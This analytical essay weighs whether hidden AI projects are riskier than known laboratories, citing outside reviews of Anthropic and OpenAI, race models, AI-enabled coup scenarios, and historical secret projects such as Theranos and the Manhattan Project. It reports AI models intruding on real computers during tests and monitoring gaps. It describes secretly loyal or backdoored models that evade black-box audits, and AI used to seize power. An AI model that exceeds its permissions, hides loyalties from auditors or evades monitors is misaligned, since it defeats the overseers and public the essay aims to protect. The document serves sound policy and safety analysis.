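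This case comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of secrecy, because the models and the company were the same and only the evidence differed. A careful reader of the public version would have put too much trust in the monitoring. However, the review was light and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so we can't tell from it how much the reviewers themselves missed.

| Problem | Who found it | Who first published it |
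|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions during tests | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| A fourth intrusion, from January | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | Anthropic |
| Harmful actions in 9 of 43 test runs | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood Research | METR and Redwood, in a summary that OpenAI could redact |
| Monitoring weaker than Anthropic's public evidence suggested | METR | METR, with Anthropic able to veto publication |

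OpenAI itself disclosed another failure in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Only researchers were using the model, so the public could not have noticed the fault.

Companies also voluntarily report some of their mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists several from the August report. For example, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, and Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. A hidden project might make the same mistakes with fewer experienced people to catch them, and no other developer could learn from them.

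In the cases in the table, outsiders found three problems and indirectly led Anthropic to a fourth. A hidden project would have had to find all of them itself. It could search its own records, as Anthropic did, which needs only compute and a willingness to look. But it would not receive a request like the one that exposed the gap in Anthropic's search.

The cases are less helpful for estimating how often scrutiny would prevent a catastrophe, because they include only problems that somebody found, and none was catastrophic. When Anthropic assessed the four intrusions, it found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. If a system did try to hide its actions, both insiders and outsiders would find them much harder to detect.

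Testing can also cause harm. All five Claude incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, four of them in tests built by the same outside partner. A hidden project that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents, but it would have been more likely to give its model real access to the internet without knowing how the model behaved there.

### How independent the scrutiny was

How much a known laboratory differs from a hidden project depends on how freely outsiders can examine it and publish what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it, but it did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Under their agreement with OpenAI, METR and Redwood published a short summary of a 61-page report and couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed from it.

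METR had better terms for its November work at Anthropic, including the right to state whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. KSL reported that METR thought Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's work was speeding up.

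But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so other researchers could not properly check METR's estimate. METR takes no payment from the companies but gets free access to their models. Mother Jones noted that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation.

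Outside pressure can change how a company presents its safety case. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text. Pressure can also correct a company's account of an accident. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the intrusions were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduced. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic's own September assessment judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned.

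A known laboratory therefore has an advantage over a hidden project, but so far a fairly modest one. Most of the outsiders were invited, in small numbers and for a few weeks. If regulators gained the right to inspect laboratories, as bank examiners can inspect banks, and to publish what they found, the advantage would grow, and secrecy would add more to the chance of a mistake than it does now.

### Whether openness makes rivals hurry

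Openness might also cause mistakes if news of one developer's progress led others to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses how much capability to sacrifice for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it sacrificed, the less likely its system is to cause a disaster. In this model, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

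For example, suppose two teams each have a capability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team loses nothing by abandoning safety completely, so the stronger team can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger team wins, but the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

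If each team knows only its own capability, its best strategy is to set safety at half its capability, and the average risk falls from 42% to 33%. If the teams don't know even their own capabilities, they both choose full safety and the risk is zero. But a developer can test its own system, so the first case is the relevant one for judging secrecy.

Secrecy can also increase the risk. Suppose capabilities range only from 0 to 1, and each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own. If neither team cuts safety so far that it would regret winning, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. When capabilities are public, a team that knows it leads by more than 0.5 can be completely safe. When they are private, the same team cuts corners in case its rival is close behind. So the model doesn't give a general reason to prefer secrecy. Whether secrecy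 reduces the risk depends on how much the teams dislike losing and how far apart their capabilities are likely to be.

A hidden project differs from both versions because its sponsor can follow OpenAI's announcements while OpenAI knows nothing about the sponsor. The known laboratories won't rush to beat a rival they haven't heard of. This is an advantage of secrecy, though probably a small one if the project is far behind them.

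Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would start an intense race that someone who neglected safety would win. He now thinks the race is largely happening anyway and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not a company announces its progress. He expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. He also changed his mind because he had underestimated the danger of a few people gaining too much power.

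Recent events at Anthropic fit the first of these points. METR found that the company's pace had doubled, even though Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. But the finding doesn't show whether rivals would go even faster if they knew more about how Anthropic sped up.

Anthropic's leaders think they would. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the race model describes the same worry.

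The argument that secrecy reduces racing is much stronger for some kinds of information than others. Learning a method that doubles the speed of research would certainly help a rival. Learning only that research has doubled in speed would help less, and METR published that fact without revealing the method. News that a model attacked real computers, or that a company's monitoring has a gap, would hardly help rivals build a stronger model, though publishing a gap before it is fixed can help attackers. Keeping methods secret can therefore reduce racing with little harm to safety, while keeping failures secret mostly prevents people from learning about them.

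### Keeping a dangerous model from thieves

Security is a separate argument for secrecy. Thieves could steal a powerful model as soon as it has been trained, even if the developer never releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* mostly criticises secret development, but it acknowledges that criminals and spies are less likely to target a model if they don't know it exists. It also compares announcing a dangerous capability to announcing a newly discovered software vulnerability, which researchers often keep secret until the maker can fix it.

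Anthropic's delay in releasing the Mythos models is a good example of this. It kept them from general release from February to June, and at first only selected partners could use them to strengthen computer defences. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems in that time, before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. An immediate release would probably have been more dangerous. But Anthropic achieved this by restricting access, which it could do while telling its partners what the models were capable of.

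Secrecy would protect the founder's project from thieves who hadn't heard of it, but it would do little to stop an engineer who copied the weights or a foreign intelligence service that had noticed the project. Kokotajlo expects the most capable foreign adversaries to learn about secret AGI work whatever its developers do. If he is right, secrecy will mainly keep out independent scientists who might have found a mistake.

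Developers can give some of those scientists access without publishing the weights. AI companies worry that evaluators might leak secrets to rivals, so at OpenAI the METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort, on company devices that never left the building. They still found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The founder could make the same arrangement with two outside experts, though two more people could then reveal the project.

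## Judging whether a few people could use a hidden system to take power

An AI system that works perfectly can still do great harm if its owner uses it to gain power over other people. In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. They worry most about the heads of leading AI companies, heads of state and military officials. They don't list hidden private projects, but much of their argument depends on secrecy.

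### Why seizing power has needed so many people

Even a dictator can't do much alone. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out orders, and millions of other people have to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or warn somebody.

The outcome of a military coup depends a lot on what soldiers expect each other to do. Tom Davidson discusses this in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they think will win. A government will survive if they all expect it to, even if most of them dislike it, and will fall if they all come to expect that instead. This is why coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions, and why open resistance by a few units can stop one.

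Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. More often, elected leaders have gradually removed the limits on their own power. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, where this took decades and needed loyal judges, legislators and officials. The public can also refuse to cooperate after a takeover. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually gave way to a more democratic one.

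By doing these people's jobs, AI could take away their power to refuse. In a July 2025 interview, the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson stresses that this requires AI to replace people completely. Soldiers with AI assistants can still refuse to fire on a crowd, but they lose that power if robots that obey one person replace them.

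Armies still depend on soldiers, so replacing them with AI is a long way off. Replacing officials is easier in some areas. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, for example, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, so a government can carry it out with fewer people who might object.

AI has gone furthest in replacing researchers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. AI led 26% of the company's research and development that month, up from under 1% in February. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them. People still make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model.

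### AI that answers to one leader

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is singular loyalty, meaning that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. A president could demand this openly by arguing that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief's orders. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. He also thinks that a leader could take power with the loyalty of only 10% of the army's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

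Secrecy adds fairly little to this danger when the leader already has the authority to give orders. But secrecy would matter if the government hid the rules for how its robots respond to illegal orders, because courts and legislators couldn't object until it was too late. The leader would still need the army to adopt the robots and somebody to pay for them.

A private sponsor can have an obedient system from the start. According to *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much models help users who want to shift power, Anthropic's policies prohibit helping with illegitimate concentration of power. A hidden project can operate without such a policy, and outsiders couldn't check whether it followed one. A totally obedient system would make staff less able to stop the sponsor by refusing to help, but it wouldn't give the sponsor authority over soldiers or officials outside the project.

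### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into an AI system, to serve one person or group. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that researchers have already produced simple examples in open-weight models. They also mention a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though that behaviour could have arisen by accident.

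Audits for hidden objectives have had mixed results. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and the company's auditing teams detected it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits from outside the model mostly missed a secret loyalty, even when the auditors knew whose interests to look for. Checks of the training data did flag it.

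*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection of test cases, also gave mixed results. It contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. An automated investigator's success rate varied greatly with how the model was trained.

Some of these test models may also be poor tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them before using them. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little hidden behaviour to find. The failures in these experiments therefore don't show that detection is hopeless, though a clean audit is still weak evidence that a model has no secret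 loyalty.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more optimistic about defence, because every secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, and defenders can check for loyalty to the likely beneficiaries. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority people to check for, or 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes every technical insider. A beneficiary nobody had heard of wouldn't be on either list. Governments could also have several companies' models check each other, since one person is unlikely to have tampered with all of them. This would stop working if one company pulled far ahead, which the essay considers more likely than not.

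The model's loyalty has to stay secret for this danger to arise, but the project's existence can be public. A hidden project is badly placed to use a secretly loyal model, because the model has no outside users to deceive. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). A hidden project's sponsor would have to persuade institutions to adopt an unknown model, or get help from someone inside a company that already supplies them. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that insiders have direct access to training systems but risk criminal prosecution if caught.

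### Exclusive access to better AI

If everyone has equally good AI, people can use it to keep each other in check. Forethought worries that a few people might instead get sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyber offence. Rising costs could leave only one or two leading developers. The head of a company could demand unrestricted access to its best model while security rules kept it from most employees.

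Secrecy probably adds more to the risk here than it does with singular loyalty. Legislators can't demand access to a capability they haven't heard of, and an army can't prepare for it. Large developers must send California reports on internal use, but these might not reveal a plan for a bloodless seizure of power because they cover only mass casualties and very costly damage.

Each of these capabilities still needs something from the outside world:

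- Good strategy needs people who will act on it, or who can be persuaded.
- Weapons design needs materials, factories and somewhere to test the weapons. Forethought points out that building an army today is slow and visible, though advanced robots could make it faster and easier to hide.
- Cyber offence needs targets that matter. Armies don't yet have enough autonomous weapons for someone to win a coup by hacking them.

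In each case, what matters is still the lead over the opponent's AI.

### Scenario: a private sponsor

Suppose the founder with thirty engineers gives up on ageing and decides to take over a large democracy. The founder has 10,000 chips and an obedient system that is some way behind the best models. Nobody outside the project knows about it.

The government can buy better AI than the founder has. Even if the system produces a brilliant plan, the founder has no soldiers or public office to carry it out. Selling the system to the army would mean revealing that it exists, passing security checks and competing with companies that have better products. Building weapons would take many suppliers and workers, at least until robots could do the work. The founder could try to recruit officers, but any of them might refuse or report the attempt.

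The plan therefore fails for ordinary reasons, and a somewhat better model wouldn't change that. The founder would need either an enormous lead, perhaps from an intelligence explosion that worked on a small number of chips, or a much weaker target. There is some precedent for a weaker target. Davidson mentions the American fruit company behind the term "banana republic", which arranged a coup in a much poorer country, though he thinks such cases are rare. AI might help a sponsor plan something similar, but soldiers in the target country would still have to take part.

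### Scenario: the head of a leading laboratory

Suppose that in a few years one company is a year ahead of its rivals, AI does almost all of its research, and military contractors use its models to design equipment. The head of the company limits the newest model to a handful of people, citing the risk of theft, and then has AI systems make future models secretly loyal. Some of those models help build the army's robots, which obey the head of the company during a political crisis.

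This person starts with nearly everything the founder lacked, but Davidson gives several reasons why the plan might still fail. Someone could keep a copy of an early model and discover its loyalty years later with a better test. An army uses hundreds of different systems, so controlling a general-purpose model wouldn't automatically give the company's head control of the weapons. Contractors and military staff would also review the designs, and they already worry about foreign spies. If employees heard about the plan, some would probably reveal it.

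The head would also have to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that a system able to hide its loyalty from auditors might also be hiding its real goals from its owner. If the owner is 95% sure the system is loyal, there is a 5% chance that the coup hands the country to the AI. Davidson replied that a company about to deploy its model widely has already accepted much of this risk, and that its own tests may be better than the auditors'. He agreed that the worry would make some leaders hesitate.

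Several parts of this scenario aren't true today. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and armies still rely on soldiers. The part about research may come true first, because Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to start developing its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

Even if the coup succeeded, other people might reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove permanent disempowerment, and that one also has to explain why the usual ways of correcting it would fail. Forethought argues they would fail because a ruler with enough AI could replace strikers, officials and even the people who had supported the coup. The pressure that worked in Ghana would then have little effect. This is plausible if AI can do nearly every job, but much less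 plausible if AI can only do research and office work.

### Who is better placed

| | Hidden private sponsor | Head of a leading laboratory | Head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | Probably none | Months ahead of the public, possibly more later | None of their own, but can press companies for access |
| Access to government and military systems | None without insiders or revealing the project | Through contracts and widely used models | Direct legal authority |
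| People who would have to stay silent | About 30 at first, more as the plan needs outside help | Potentially hundreds today, perhaps a handful after automation | Few, if the leader claims in public that each step is legal |

The founder's best advantage is a small staff. Suppose each person who knows about a plan has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for a year is then 97% with three people, 74% with 30 and 0.7% with 500. If AI cut the number of people who had to know about a company's plan from 500 to three, the company would be more likely than the founder is now to keep its plan secret. These figures are only illustrative, and people who know only a small part of a plan may not realise there is anything to expose.

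Outsiders gain some advantage because governments, journalists and auditors are watching the famous companies and the head of state, but this may not make outsiders more dangerous. Suppose a laboratory's head would have a 5% chance of success with nobody watching, and scrutiny stops 80% of attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chance falls to 1%. If the founder faces no scrutiny but has only a 0.1% chance, it would take about ten such founders to create the same total risk as the laboratory's head.

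The founder of a secret laboratory wouldn't escape scrutiny for long, because a coup eventually has to involve the army or the government. Scrutiny of known laboratories may also be less useful against a coup than it looks. METR's reviews of Anthropic were mainly about AI acting against its developer, but a company's head could attempt a coup with AI that does exactly what they ask, through accounts and computers they are allowed to use. A hidden system inside a known laboratory is therefore a bigger coup risk than an entirely secret laboratory.

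### What Davidson's 10% rests on

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was "10%, but it's very made up". A month earlier, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he had put it at about 10% over 30 years, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI.

He considers it fairly likely that a few companies will control superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want more influence. He is less sure that a leader would go as far as creating a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. He illustrates his estimate of roughly 10% with two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. He then wonders whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the head of state. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each would give 19%.

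The answer changes quickly with the inputs. If each step had a 20% chance, the result would be 4%, and at 60% each it would be 36%. Davidson's number is an informed guess by someone who has studied the subject closely, and he presents it as one. He was thinking about companies and the government, so his number isn't an estimate of how likely a hidden private project is to take power. Some of the risk he describes also doesn't depend on secrecy, because a president could take the singular-loyalty route in public.

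### Gains short of a coup

A private sponsor has a much better chance of gaining more limited power. Manipulating a share price, blackmailing an official or influencing a local election doesn't require an army, and the sponsor's AI only has to be better than what a single target can use.

A system could manipulate a market by spreading false stories about a company whose shares the sponsor was trading. The sponsor would still have to trade through a broker or exchange, whose records would give investigators a place to start. The system could also break into a victim's computer to find embarrassing material for blackmail. The GLM 5.3 test described earlier suggests that an attack on an outdated browser might cost only about $1,000 to develop. But the sponsor would still depend on the victim giving in instead of going to the police.

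Political influence is harder to judge because much of it is legal. A rich person can already hire lobbyists, lawyers and writers. AI could do more of this work for less money, and without employees who might object to a dishonest campaign. Davidson recalled an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview in which AI tailored its arguments to individual readers and was about as persuasive as the top few per cent of human commenters. Filan understood that the researchers would not publish the study because they had broken the forum's rules. It is therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that a sponsor might not need superintelligence to change people's minds.

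Secrecy makes these schemes somewhat easier, because victims don't know what is being used against them. But much of the added danger comes from running the system privately. Known developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor customers for misuse, whereas a sponsor with a private copy can remove the refusals and use the model unmonitored. Someone who openly ran a downloaded open-weight model could do the same.

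Small gains can also make larger ones easier. Trading profits can buy more chips, and a blackmailed official might be the one responsible for inspecting AI companies.

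## Checking the argument against past secret projects

Nobody has documented a covert AI project run for personal gain, but four secret projects in other fields are well documented: a scientist's attempt to edit human embryos, a fraudulent blood-testing company, the Soviet biological weapons programme and the American project to build the atomic bomb. They offer a rough check on whether secrecy makes mistakes worse and how long people can keep a large secret.

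### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, is the closest match to the founder with thirty engineers. In June 2016 he started a project to edit human embryos so that the children would resist HIV, although Chinese regulations explicitly banned editing embryos for reproduction. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In October 2018 one volunteer gave birth to twin girls, and a third edited child was born later.

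Provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had raised the money and organised the team himself, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). He recruited eight couples using a fake ethics certificate. Because the rules barred HIV carriers from fertility treatment, he had other people take the volunteers' blood tests. The doctors who performed the fertility treatment may not have known that the embryos had been edited, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019).

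In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It found that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Zhang (2019) reported in *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice* that the court also said he had launched the project after learning that the technology might make money.

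He Jiankui pleaded guilty, but the court heard the case in private, and the earlier investigators published no documents. The hospital named on the ethics certificate said that its committee had never met about the project and that the signatures looked forged, but it had an obvious reason to deny involvement. The commercial motive has some independent support. Cohen (2019) reports in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* that in August 2017 He Jiankui asked a consultant to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism".

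His publicist later counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing, including a Nobel laureate, several American scientists and at least one Chinese politician. Some objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician, spent at least half an hour telling him why the plan was wrong and then assumed he had dropped it, but the trial was already well under way. When Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, learned of a pregnancy, he warned of the risk to the child and asked not to be kept informed. Nobody in Cohen's account went to a regulator or a journalist.

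The secret came out because He Jiankui wanted to publish. The journal *Nature* requires authors to register clinical trials, so he posted a description of his trial in a public registry on 8 November 2018. MIT Technology Review found it and broke the story on 25 November, 29 months after the project began. He had planned to announce the births himself a month or two later. A sponsor who only wanted a private treatment for ageing would have no paper to submit, and so would not have this reason to register a trial.

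Secrecy probably made the experiment worse. In MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), Kiran Musunuru, a geneticist who read the unpublished manuscript, explains that he saw at once that different cells in the embryos had different edits. The twins might therefore still be vulnerable to HIV and might carry undetected harmful edits. The manuscript omitted this problem. The team could also have made the same edits in laboratory cells and exposed those to HIV before starting a pregnancy, and a genuine ethics review would probably have required this.

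But secrecy was only part of the problem. He Jiankui knew from his own animal experiments that edits could be uneven, and he went ahead after several experts had warned him. By faking the review, he avoided anyone with the power to stop him. This fits the earlier argument about who can refuse better than the argument that more reviewers would find more faults.

Punishment hasn't ended his interest in the subject. According to WIRED's *BABY MAKER*, he left prison in 2022, has set up an independent laboratory in Beijing, and is again talking about editing embryos, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

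### Theranos

Theranos, a private company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It raised more than $700 million from investors, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's statement *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Its device, the Edison, could do only a few tests, and not reliably.

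The company hid this from investors, patients and its retail partner, the pharmacy chain Walgreens. An appeals court opinion, included in a filing to the U.S. Supreme Court (2026), describes the demonstrations that Theranos gave to important visitors. The visitors sat with a device that appeared to be analysing their blood but was running an empty program, while staff tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

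Scientists outside Theranos had almost nothing to examine. For *Stealth research* (2015), Ioannidis searched a large database of medical papers and found only two by Theranos employees, neither about the company's technology. Theranos' lawyers then tried to persuade him to withdraw or soften his criticism, according to The Stanford Daily.

Many people inside Theranos could see the problem. McGinn's *Startup Ethics* (2022) describes ten scientists and engineers who tried to prevent harm or raised concerns, eight of whom resigned. One of them, Tyler Shultz, worked on a syphilis test that detected 65% of infected samples on the first run and 80% on the second, but the company's report claimed 95%. Another, Erika Cheung, twice saw an Edison, the company's blood-testing device, fail a quality check before it was due to test a patient's blood. A colleague deleted two data points as outliers, ran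 the patient's sample and sent out the result.

Theranos began testing customers' blood in Walgreens shops in September 2013, and the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015. The reporter, John Carreyrou, said he could not have reported the story without Shultz, Cheung and a former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, according to Michigan Public (2022). Cheung also wrote to the federal regulator, whose inspectors arrived unannounced in September 2015 and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy".

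The harm to patients depended almost entirely on secrecy, because Walgreens is unlikely to have offered the tests if it had known how often the Edison failed. One woman received a false positive result for HIV. Theranos eventually voided tens of thousands of results, and 75,217 customers in Arizona received a total of $4.65 million in refunds.

Holmes was sentenced to just over 11 years in prison for defrauding investors, though the jury acquitted her on the charges involving patients. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, was convicted on all counts and sentenced to nearly 13 years. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

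Theranos hid how poorly its technology worked, whereas people mostly worry that an undisclosed AI project would hide how capable its system is. The closer parallel is with safety testing. A team in a hurry to launch an AI system could delete a bad result as an outlier, as the Theranos laboratory did, or test one version and use another. Theranos did something similar when an outside agency sent it samples to check its accuracy, reporting results only from commercial machines although it often used its own Edison device for patients.

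Theranos' trade secrets were a reasonable excuse for withholding blueprints but a poor one for avoiding honest tests. In an outside accuracy check, only the agency knows what is in each sample, so it can judge the laboratory's answers without seeing how the machine works.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons and came into force in 1975. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but worked on weapons. Biopreparat grew to perhaps 30,000 staff, most of whom knew only their own part of the work. The government wanted a military advantage, and some officials believed the United States was cheating too, though it had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

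The programme's worst known accident happened in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, at a plant run by the army rather than Biopreparat. On 2 April 1979 the plant released anthrax spores over part of the city. At least 66 people died, and some later accounts put the toll above 100. According to a second-hand account by Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, workers had removed a clogged filter, nobody recorded this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without it.

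Secrecy may not have caused this leak, since a missing filter can cause one at any plant, but it slowed the response. The first patients fell ill within days, but local doctors didn't identify anthrax until about 10 April, after an autopsy. Many victims developed symptoms more than a week after breathing in the spores. If the army had warned the city on the first day, doctors could have given antibiotics to many of them before they became ill.

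Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists kept tissue samples and notes. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson investigated in the early 1990s and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on 2 April. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible, 13 years after the leak.

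American officials suspected a violation soon after the accident, but they badly underestimated the size of the programme. They learned how large it was from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty came into force. The work continued for a time after his defection. The Soviet government denied the violation when Western leaders raised it privately, and Soviet hosts obstructed the British and American experts who visited some of the sites in 1991.

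The Soviet biological weapons program is the best precedent for a covert AI project that breaks a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and each side could interpret the other's ordinary research as cheating. The program also shows that exposing a violation doesn't necessarily end it, especially when the violator is a powerful state.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them didn't know what they were helping to make. The government hid the project's cost, about $2 billion, in the military budget and told only a handful of congressional leaders its purpose, in 1944. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, asked about one of the project's sites in 1943 and agreed to stop when the Secretary of War asked him to. He learned the details only after he became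 president in April 1945.

Soviet intelligence knew far more about the atomic bomb project than Congress. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave it information about the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of an American one. The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when the United States announced that it had bombed Hiroshima. Kokotajlo expects the same pattern with secret AGI.

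The Manhattan Project had a good reason for secrecy at first, since its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. That reason disappeared when it became clear that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 for that reason. Hardly anyone else did, and the project continued in secret.

The scientists also had to consider whether a bomb could destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe checked the calculation and found this extremely unlikely, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

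Teller and two colleagues set out the fuller argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy lost with the energy gained, using pessimistic assumptions about how easily nitrogen would react. The losses were always at least about 1.6 times the gains, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures far above anything the bombs of the time could produce. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

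This case counts against the claim that a secret project can't check itself. An insider raised a catastrophic risk, a rival expert examined it, and they reached the right answer. But the people checking included several of the best physicists alive, and they could calculate the answer from known physics. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation to determine whether an AI system will turn against its developers.

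Experts working in secret could also be badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb from the same laboratory exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A similar error in the 1942 calculation would have been far worse.

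The atmosphere question also gives a real example of an acceptable-risk threshold. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance of ignition had been above about three in a million. Bethe disputed that anyone had calculated such a probability, so hindsight may have influenced the number. Still, Compton's threshold is 50,000 times lower than the earlier model's 15% for a selfish 65-year-old. Even with a strong wartime motive to hurry, a leader could at least think that a tiny risk to everyone was too much.

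Most of the bomb's harm came from its deliberate use on two cities, and secrecy probably wasn't decisive in that, since 85% of Americans approved of the bombings in a Gallup poll in August 1945. Secrecy did matter for people closer to the project. The army didn't warn residents downwind of the first test in New Mexico. Doctors working with the project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947 without their informed consent, which left the patients little chance to object.

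### How many people can keep a secret

| Case | People who knew | Time hidden | What revealed it | Clearest harm from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | His team and about 60 outsiders | 29 months | A registry entry and a reporter | No genuine review before the pregnancies |
| Theranos | Unknown, but at least ten staff raised concerns | Two years after it began testing customers | Employees, a reporter and inspectors | Patients relied on bad tests |
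| Biopreparat | Perhaps 30,000 staff, most knowing only a part | More than 14 years after the treaty began | A defector | Slower treatment after the related army leak |
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 workers at its peak, most unaware of its purpose | About three years | The government's own announcement | People exposed without warning or consent |

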